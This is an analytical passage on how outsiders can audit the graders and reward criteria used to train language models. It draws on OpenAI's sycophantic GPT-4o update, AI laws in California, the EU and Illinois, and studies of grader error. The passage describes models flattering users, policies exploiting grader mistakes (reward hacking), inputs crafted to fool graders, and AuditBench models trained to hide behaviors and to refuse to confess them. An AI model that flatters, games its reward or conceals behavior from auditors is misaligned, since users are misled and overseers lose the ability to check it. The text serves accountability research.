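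The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* dated April 11, two weeks before the update, already had a passage on the principle "Don't be sycophantic". A published copy of the document also states that OpenAI's production models "do not yet fully reflect" it, and that the public text may not include every detail.

The Model Spec was one of several influences on the reward. OpenAI trains with reward signals that cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. The company says that the choice of signals and their weighting shape the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with candidate improvements to how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Together, the company believes, they weakened its primary reward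 signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that are harmless one at a time can do this, as an example with invented numbers shows. A user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 0.6. Two new signals measure what users like, and the frank answer scores 0.3 on each while the flattering one scores 0.9.

| How the reward is made up | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
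|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 85% primary, 15% one new signal | 0.725 | 0.645 |
| 70% primary, 15% each new signal | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With either new signal alone, the frank answer still scores higher, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem. With both, training favors the flattering answer. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights on its reward signals, and some of its changes weren't reward signals, so the example illustrates the company's explanation without confirming it. Throughout the example, the written standard and the primary signal's scores for both answers stay the same.

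OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. Its automated evaluations found no problems, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. None of the evaluations it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and released the update, which it now says was the wrong decision.

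The company watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals for the next two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison criticized this account as "relatively thin". He was delighted with the longer one of May 2, which he compared to a good report on a system outage. In it, OpenAI also admitted that the release notes had contained too little information about the changes.

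OpenAI promised to treat problems of model behavior, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the numbers looked good. It said it would add sycophancy to its launch evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. It also promised to get better at evaluating whether its models follow the Model Spec, because "stating our goals isn't enough on its own".

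### Who can claim the episode

This case strongly supports critics of readable criteria. An auditor who read the Model Spec on April 24, the day before the release, would have found a clear principle against flattery in a version less than two weeks old, and so would have had less reason to worry about flattery than someone who had read nothing. The flattery came from the mixture of reward signals, which outsiders couldn't see, and OpenAI hadn't told the public that the mixture had changed.

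Defenders can reply that the new signal was the least readable part of the reward. A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer but not why, a weakness it shares with the preference data behind a learned reward model. If OpenAI's account is right, a signal with no stated criteria weakened the one that had restrained the model. That supports writing more criteria, or at least publishing each signal's weight.

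The trial results also support the defenders of published criteria. Users in the trial seemed to like the flattering model, and without a written standard OpenAI could have cited their approval and called the update a success. Instead, it had to describe the behavior as something its own document discouraged. In the terms Fuller applied to governments, the company conceded a lack of congruence between its announced rule and its practice.

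But OpenAI's accounts don't support the stronger claim that the Model Spec caused the correction. They attribute the discovery to usage, user feedback and internal signals, and the company would probably have withdrawn a model that so many people found unpleasant even without a published rule. The Model Spec's effect on how OpenAI explained the failure is clearer than its effect on how OpenAI found it. Alan Chan gives the document a larger role in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. He cites the rollback as a case in which a specification served as a baseline for spotting a deviation and deciding to act. The two readings are compatible if staff were judging the feedback against the Model Spec, but OpenAI's accounts don't describe how staff reached the decision.

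Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI, which is a further difficulty for both sides. Outsiders could not check whether the thumbs-up signal was to blame, because they would need the reward signals, their weights and a training run without the new signal. The account is more believable because it counts against OpenAI's interests in many places, but the company chose what to disclose. It also chose to answer its critics, and no law obliged it to explain how it had weighted a reward.

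### California's ban on false statements

Legislators have since made some published texts binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework has ten headings, including dangerous capabilities, mitigations and the use of outside assessors. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

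The company also must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. The full act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption during the bill's passage.

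The exemption separates safety-washing from honest error. A company that believes, on reasonable grounds, that its grader enforces its criteria does not violate the act by saying so, even if it is mistaken. But the exemption covers only statements. A company that fails to comply with its own framework faces the same maximum penalty, and the act has no good-faith exception for that violation. If the framework describes a practice, a company can therefore breach the act by unintentionally departing from it.

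Suppose a company states in its framework that it trains its models to refuse help with biological weapons by rewarding them against a list of criteria, and that it uses only graders that agree with experts on 90% of test cases. The company then switches to a cheaper grader and forgets to test it. It has probably violated its framework, even if unintentionally. A rival that states only that it "applies suitable mitigations during training" could make the same change without violating its own framework. The act requires each company to describe its approach to mitigations but doesn't specify the level of detail, so a company that describes its grader more specifically takes on more legal risk.

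Most reward criteria fall outside SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Criteria on apologies, medical completeness or political balance are unrelated to such risks. The flattering update to GPT-4o would almost certainly not have breached SB 53 had the law been in force. Other legal duties still apply, so a customer deceived about a rubric might have a claim under general consumer law.

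### The EU's description of intended behavior

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the subject of reward criteria, because it covers how companies want their models to behave. Measure 7.1 requires companies that sign the code to include a specification of the model's intended operation in its Model Report. The Future of Life Institute quotes the four parts of this specification: the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritize different principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt.

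The commitment applies to models with "systemic risk", a category that includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that regulators will presume that a company adhering to the code complies with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission suggests they compare their own measures with the code's.

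The code's text leaves open how detailed the principles must be. Chan argues that the specification exists to help the EU's AI Office judge whether a company's safety measures suit the risks, so a principle needs every detail that could significantly affect those risks. For example, "Do not comply with requests for obtaining CBRN weapons" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear ones) leaves unclear whether the model may give general facts about them, so the principle would need to say if even those are off limits. Chan also thinks companies must explain how the model should resolve conflicts between principles, but only for conflicts that matter for serious risks. He counts more than 800 possible conflicts between pairs of principles in OpenAI's Model Spec alone, and considers documenting them all an extreme burden. His interpretation doesn't bind the AI Office.

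Chan also suggests how the AI Office might catch a company that leaves an intention out of its specification. If the company advertises that its model can work alone for hours, it evidently has intentions about autonomy, and the office can ask why the specification doesn't mention them. An earlier version of Anthropic's constitution had no principles on autonomy. A company that tests its model for sycophancy also presumably intends the model not to be sycophantic.

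The office could check system prompts more directly than principles, because a system prompt is part of the running product. Outsiders regularly extract the prompts of chat products and post them online, so an official can see whether the prompt in the report resembles the one in use. Principles describe what the company wants, so comparing them with the product means judging how the model behaves.

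Under the EU code, the AI Office receives the Model Report, and the public gets at most a high-level summary. An earlier calculation about rubrics suggested that one suspicious reader among many may be enough to prompt a test. Companies under the code lose the advantage of having many readers, but the AI Office can demand answers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, and from then on it could request information, ask for access to models and order recalls.

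### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois enacted an AI safety law, SB 315, in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains much the same framework, definitions and ban on false statements as California's law, and its framework duties start in 2028. Unlike the laws of California and New York, it requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, if that is later.

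The Illinois auditor must decide whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the act that contains the framework duties, including the duty to comply with the framework itself. The company must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. Companies in both Illinois and California may redact trade secrets from published documents if they generally describe what they removed and why. A developer could easily regard its grader prompts and aggregation weights as trade secrets. If it redacted them, the Illinois auditor would still see the text, while the public in California would see only the description of the redaction.

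The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and any material departures from the act's requirements. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A company that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. As in California, only the Attorney General can sue.

An auditor under this law might still look mainly at procedures. The report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out. Power thought auditors had come to prefer this kind of evidence to examining the work itself. But the auditor must also judge whether the company complies with the framework, and can't reach a finding on a claim about training without looking at some training records.

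### How far any of these rules reaches the grader

The three texts compare as follows.

| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must write | A framework for catastrophic risk | A specification of intended behavior | A framework for catastrophic risk |
| Who reads it | The public, with redactions | The AI Office | The public, with redactions, and an auditor without them |
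| Who can act on a breach | Attorney General | European Commission, under the AI Act | Attorney General |
| Graders or reward weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the list of what a specification must contain | Not mentioned |

The "model weights" in both state laws are the parameters of the finished model, which companies must protect from theft. The laws cover a grader only if the company describes it in its framework, or if the auditor in Illinois needs its records to check another claim about training.

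In Europe, a company could satisfy Chan's reading of the specification with an excellent statement of principles and a poor grader. The poor grader would come to light only if the AI Office used its other powers to ask how the company turned its principles into rewards. Chan notes that some companies use their stated principles to shape models in training. An official who accepted a specification as a safety measure for that reason could reasonably ask whether the training worked.

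Employees could also reveal how a grader works, because they can see what outsiders can't. Both states protect employees who report that a developer has violated the act, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. An engineer who knows that a grader ignores half the criteria in a medical rubric probably doesn't qualify, and the grader's failure probably doesn't violate the act. California legislators also removed contractors from the protections, according to the analysis for the Assembly, so an outside specialist hired to check a grader against biological-weapons criteria would have to rely on other law.

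These rules create a duty to explain and the possibility of consequences, two things Bovens thought accountability needed and a rubric alone lacks. But they cover only a small part of what developers train models to do. For the rest, including flattery, published criteria bind a company mainly because breaking them in public would be embarrassing, and outsiders can embarrass it only if they find the breach.

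## How an auditor can test the grader against the text

An outsider who suspects that a developer has broken its published criteria has to find verdicts that the text doesn't support. The auditor collects responses, works out from the text what each verdict should be, and counts how often the grader's verdict differs. The auditor can then rely on a measured error rate rather than on how well the criteria are written. That rate is useful only if the auditor has the right grader, samples the right responses and finds competent people to apply the criteria.

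### Setting up the comparison

The auditor needs the criteria as the developer used them in training, the grader, and the prompt sent to the grader with each response. The prompt in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* let a response meet a criterion without covering every item listed, if the items were examples. A criterion might ask for ways to save electricity, such as LED bulbs, a lower thermostat setting and unplugged devices. Under that prompt, an answer that recommends only LED bulbs passes. An auditor without the prompt would probably count that pass as an error, though the grader had followed its instructions. The public would misread the criterion in the same way, which is a good reason to publish the prompt too.

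The auditor should also check that this grader trained the policy. If the developer kept a training log, the auditor can pick a few hundred recorded verdicts at random, give the grader the same responses and criteria again, and see whether the verdicts match. A few mismatches are normal because a grader's output varies slightly between runs, but many mismatches suggest a different grader or prompt. A developer that falsified the log to fit a substitute grader would pass this check.

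Next, people apply the criteria to a fresh sample of responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. Two readers should judge each response separately, because their disagreements show where the text allows more than one reading. Suppose an auditor tests three criteria on 100 responses each, with these invented results:

| Criterion | Both readers agreed | Grader said met, both readers said unmet | Grader said unmet, both readers said met |
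|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | 98 | 1 | 0 |
| Contains judgmental language | 82 | 2 | 3 |
| Names three warning signs and explains each | 95 | 24 | 1 |

The grader handles apologies well. The readers disagreed on 18 of the responses that might be judgmental, so the text allows either decision on those. The grader does badly on warning signs. It gave credit for them in 24 responses where both readers found them missing, and a policy in training can exploit errors of that kind. Combining all three criteria gives 31 contradictions in the 275 cases where the readers agreed, or 11%. That figure would make the grader look mediocre on every criterion, when it is good at two and bad at one.

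### How many verdicts to check

Suppose the auditor checks n verdicts and finds no errors. If the grader's true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean sample is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a grader gets 5% of its verdicts wrong, the probability that 59 verdicts are all correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. An auditor who finds no error in 59 verdicts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 verdicts with no errors. An auditor who decides in advance to tolerate one error needs 93 verdicts for the 5% bound.

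The formula assumes independent random draws, so 59 verdicts on one long answer mostly measure the grader's accuracy on that answer. The bound also covers only the average error rate across the pool the auditor sampled. Suppose a grader always misjudged one of the 21 propositions in OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards and never misjudged the others. If the pool contained equal numbers of each proposition, the grader's error rate would be 4.8%. The auditor could truthfully report a rate below 5% even if the faulty proposition was the one about disallowed content. Testing every proposition separately takes 21 × 59 = 1,239 verdicts, or about 21 hours for one reader at a minute each. Nobody can do this for several hundred thousand machine-written criteria, so the auditor has to test those by type, starting with compound criteria.

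A zero-error standard would fail almost any grader on long rubrics. Scale AI's strong grader agreed with the three-model reference panel on 92.1% of medical criteria. If its disagreements were independent, it would have less than a 1% chance of matching the panel on 59 verdicts in a row. The panel's own members would usually fail too. Each agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of medical verdicts, so under the same assumption their chances would range from 6% to 19%.

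The auditor should compare the grader's disagreement rate with the rate among qualified readers, and report a range. Forty disagreements in 400 verdicts is a rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 13%. The grader is doing about as well as the text permits if the readers disagree with one another 9% of the time, but not if they disagree only 2% of the time.

### Why the sample has to come from the trained model

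Developers can most easily test a grader before training, on responses from the untrained model or on responses written for the purpose. Even a careful test at this stage can miss an important fault, because training makes whatever the grader wrongly credits more common. For example, a grader might wrongly pass any response containing "as specialists agree", a phrase that appears in one of every 1,000 responses from the untrained model. A random sample of 59 of the untrained model's responses has a 94% chance of not containing the phrase, and a sample of 300 has a 74% chance. If 60% of the trained model's responses contain it, an auditor who reads five at random has a 99% chance of seeing it.

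In the Scale AI medical run with the weak grader, the share of undeserved new credit likewise ended at about twice what the grader's errors on the untrained model's responses would predict. To catch this, researchers have sampled responses throughout training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of graders that check answers to math problems, drew 1,000 training queries at each saved checkpoint of the policy, generated responses, and compared the training reward with GPT-4o's verdicts. A widening gap suggests that the policy is exploiting the grader. The study found reward hacking with graders fine-tuned for the task, while an untrained grader and a rule-based checker stayed more stable. Fine-tuning is meant to make a grader more accurate, so a test before the policy was trained might well have favored the graders that later failed.

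An auditor who arrives after training can test the grader on responses from earlier in training only if the developer kept those responses or the checkpoints that produced them. Wang and colleagues point out that most earlier methods for detecting reward hacking were built for tasks with checkable answers, and that finding it in raw records of open-ended responses remains difficult. If the developer kept nothing, the auditor can still run the grader on the finished model's answers, which are the most useful single sample because the public uses that model.

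### When the checker is another model

Human readers are slow and physicians are expensive, so researchers often use a second language model to check the grader. But the second model can also misread the criteria, and so can a third model used to check the second.

When Mu and colleagues evaluated Rule-Based Rewards, they automatically scored the finished models with the same propositions that had supplied the training reward, and they acknowledged that the errors in training and evaluation might be correlated. If the grader couldn't recognize some kind of disallowed content, it would miss that content in both. They cited the grader's high accuracy on the hand-labeled responses as some reassurance, but they had tuned its prompts on those same responses.

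They also ran two stronger checks. In one, two other automated tools, Meta's Llama Guard 2 and the team's own moderation model, classified the models' answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The moderation model had also selected the prompts. The table gives the share of answers that each tool classified as free of disallowed content.

| Judge | Model trained only to be helpful | Model trained on human safety labels | Model trained with rules |
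|---|---|---|---|
| The rules' own propositions | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| The team's moderation model | 73.7% | 99.0% | 95.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.7% | 98.8% | 95.2% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, so it is unlikely that the rules were just favoring the model they had been used to train. But the judges differ by 16 points on how often the helpful-only model was safe, and comparing them with one another can't show which was right.

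The other check was a blind evaluation by the team's own researchers. They also found the model trained on human labels the safest. None of its answers contained disallowed content, compared with 2.7% for the model trained with rules. The human and automated scores for overall balance ranked the three models in the same order.

Checking a grader with a second model misses any errors the two share. Suppose each gets 10% of yes/no verdicts wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of responses (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and the auditor knows that one of them is wrong on each of those. If they get the same responses wrong, they never disagree, and the auditor reports perfect agreement for a grader with a 10% error rate.

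Scale AI's researchers drew their panel of models from three companies to reduce this risk, but they say the panel may still share faults with the graders it checked. The models agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of verdicts but scored only 79 to 81 out of 100 against medical and science experts. These figures come from different measures and different responses, so one can't be subtracted from the other. They could reflect reading habits that the models share and the experts lack, or disagreement among the experts themselves. The researchers note that physicians and other professionals agree with one another at about the same level.

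For narrow criteria, an auditor needs no authority beyond ordinary readers, because the published text means what an informed person would take it to mean. If ten people call "I'm sorry" an apology, no higher authority could show that they are wrong. Medical criteria are harder to check because physicians can be wrong about the facts. For both kinds of criteria, an auditor can save money by having people judge a few hundred verdicts, using those judgments to measure how often the checking model errs, and then letting the model check thousands.

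### Responses written to fool the grader

An auditor can use a random sample to estimate how often the grader errs on typical responses. But training favors responses that the grader scores too highly, so the auditor should also try to write such responses.

Sarkar did this with financial rules in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026). The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and its Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. These standards are as broad as anything in a typical rubric. Sarkar assembled 168 fictional cryptoasset promotions and had graders decide whether each complied. The main grader was gpt-oss:120b, which was also the strong grader in Scale AI's experiments.

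On ordinary promotions, the grader was right 96% of the time about fairness and clarity and 74% of the time about the Consumer Duty. Sarkar then tested 28 promotions that broke the rules but contained reassuring phrases, such as "Client can absorb a total loss". Accuracy on the fairness rule barely changed, at 92%, but accuracy on the Consumer Duty fell to 27%, much worse than chance. Sarkar calls this "compliance theatre", and it resembles the errors in the Scale AI runs, where graders gave credit for things a response had not actually supplied. Simpler tools that only measured how similar a promotion was to stored examples did better on the doctored promotions, at 67%, because they couldn't read the inserted phrases as evidence. On ordinary promotions, these tools did no better than chance.

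On the doctored Consumer Duty texts, a second grader from another company agreed with the first hardly more than chance would predict (kappa of 0.16, against 0.49 on the ordinary texts). Sarkar concludes that the model is at fault, not the texts, but the disagreement alone shows only that at least one grader was often wrong.

The benchmark also measured calibration. A grader is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.22 to 0.27 for this grader. Rescaling the confidences using 20 labeled examples cut it to between 0.04 and 0.10. Poor calibration does little harm in a rubric that counts only yes/no verdicts. But in Rule-Based Rewards, penalties scale with the grader's confidence, so an overconfident grader can apply a penalty of the wrong size even when its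 verdict is correct. An auditor of such a system needs the probabilities as well as the verdicts.

Sarkar also tried to save money by having a keyword count decide the clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to the language model. This method got every doctored fairness text wrong, because the keyword count gave wrong verdicts with high confidence and the texts never reached the language model. An auditor who reviews only the grader's low-confidence verdicts would miss its high-confidence errors in the same way.

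These results rest on little data. One person prepared the summaries of the rules and set the labels, and a model from the same family as the main grader wrote the promotions. The 28 doctored texts cover two principles, so each accuracy figure on them depends on about 14 cases. The results show that a grader with good ordinary accuracy can fail badly on one principle, but how often this happens is still unknown.

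### Replacing the grader with code

A developer could avoid much of this testing by removing the grader. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models translate criteria into short Python programs that score a response directly. A program can handle conditions that a weighted checklist can't. If a user mentions a penicillin allergy, for instance, it can reward alternatives to penicillin and penalize recommending amoxicillin without a warning. The same response always gets the same score, and an auditor can read the program line by line, change a rule and run it again.

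The researchers tested how often each method preferred the better of two responses. Chance would give 0.50.

| Benchmark | Written criteria with a grader | Best of nine code versions | GPT-5.5 choosing without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| ArgQuality (arguments) | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| HelpSteer (general helpfulness) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

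The code did well on arguments and general helpfulness and ran up to 192 times faster than the grader. But the comparison favors the code, partly because the best of nine versions was picked after the scores were known. On HealthBench, the nine ranged from 0.40 to 0.53. The grader for the written criteria was also a small model, Qwen3-30B. When Scale AI's researchers considered what seems to be the same model as a training grader, it matched their panel on only 62% of medical criteria and wrongly credited 37%. A better grader would probably have narrowed the gap.

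The code was barely better than chance on medical answers, where an auditor would most want certainty. A program can check whether an answer contains the word "emergency", but not whether sending a particular patient to the emergency room was wise.

Dhole and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test whether people can understand the programs, which become harder to read as they become more expressive. They warn that a policy could learn to trigger the checks without showing the behavior the checks are meant to detect, particularly if anyone uses the programs as training rewards. They add that the models that wrote the programs may have memorized parts of the benchmarks. One generated function, score_accuracy, declared a maximum of 20 points although its parts added up to 19.

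That function's name could mislead an auditor more than its arithmetic. An auditor who sees a function named "accuracy" may assume that it checks whether claims are true, when code of this kind mostly checks words and structure. When a rule is written as code, the verdict follows from the rule, but the rule's name can still misdescribe what it measures. Any programmer with the file can find that mismatch without the developer's help. Code therefore suits criteria with a definite target, such as a word limit or a required heading, and an auditor can reasonably ask why a developer left those to a language model.

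### What access each test needs

Most of these tests need the developer's cooperation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks querying a system and otherwise rely mainly on what the company tells them, including its statements about training. At the second, they work for months with internal documents, staff interviews and samples of training logs. The third gives them full access over several years, and the fourth is meant to withstand a company that tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level achievable now, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and don't think the upper two are feasible yet.

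Their list of what an auditor might examine has no separate entry for the grader used in training, so the levels in this table are inferred from the access they describe.

| Test | Access needed | Likely level | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the finished model | Ordinary queries | 1 | Which part of the reward caused a fault |
| Run the grader on chosen responses | Criteria, prompt, and queries to the grader | 2 | Whether this grader trained the model |
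| Check recorded verdicts | A sample of training logs | 2 | Whether the unsampled logs are similar, or the logs are genuine |
| Follow the whole run | All logs, checkpoints and training data | 3 | Whether the company has deceived them in a very sophisticated way |

An auditor can sometimes uncover hidden behaviors by questioning only the finished model. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as sycophantic deference or a secret geopolitical loyalty, that the models don't admit to when asked. They then had an AI agent investigate the models with various tools. The agent did best with tools that only queried the model, especially those that used other models to generate varied prompts, though tools for looking inside the network sometimes helped. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behavior in, and extra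 training against confessing made the audits harder. The researchers planted these behaviors deliberately, so the results may not carry over to habits that a faulty grader produces by accident. An auditor who discovers that a model flatters people still needs access to the grader to learn whether it ignored a criterion against flattery or was never given one.

Brundage and colleagues summarize several reasons developers have to refuse auditors deep access. Such access could expose valuable intellectual property or help someone steal or sabotage a model. Privacy law limits who may see some data, trade-secret protection limits wider sharing, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from some material. An auditor who works for several companies could also carry information from one to another.

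These reasons are stronger for some parts of a reward than for others. Training logs can contain users' conversations, so the privacy concern is serious there. The grader's parameters are valuable, but an auditor doesn't need them, since the developer can run the grader on its own machines and return verdicts. However, a developer that can watch the test can prepare for it. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for mutually protected evaluations, but so far only on small, non-commercial systems. For sensitive documents, Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that companies already use in mergers, such as isolated rooms and teams bound to confidentiality. They say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavorable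 conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Cost is another obstacle. The proposal estimates, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. Those audits cover a company's safety practices broadly, so testing one grader against one rubric should cost far less. Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain from the additional auditing they recommend.

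### What the auditor should write down

A test result can give false assurance if readers don't know how limited the test was. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard list of what an audit report should disclose, including who the auditors are, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. They scored 20 evaluation reports on AI models from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside groups, from 0 (no information) to 2 (full information). The reports averaged 1.25 on what they had evaluated, but 0.35 on access and 0.15 on how the auditors were chosen and paid. Readers of most of these reports couldn't have told whether the evaluators had seen everything or very little. The scores measure only disclosure, so a poor score doesn't mean the evaluation was bad.

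The developer's records need similar care. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can establish a finding of fact only if it records what kind of event each entry is and how the entries relate to one another. He wrote about AI agents, but training logs raise the same problem. A list of rewards shows that a response earned 0.8, but not which criteria the grader marked as met. A list of verdicts that doesn't identify the version of each criterion can't prove a breach if the developer reworded the criteria during training. Janssen has designed an experiment to test his claim on panels of experts but hasn't reported results. His claim also excludes evaluative judgments. A complete log could prove that the grader passed a response on a criterion, but people would still have to read the response to decide whether it should have passed.

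Test results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change. For a grader, those facts are its version, its prompt, the text and weights of the criteria, and the stage of training that the sample came from. If a developer switches to a cheaper grader the following month, the error rate changes and the old report no longer applies.
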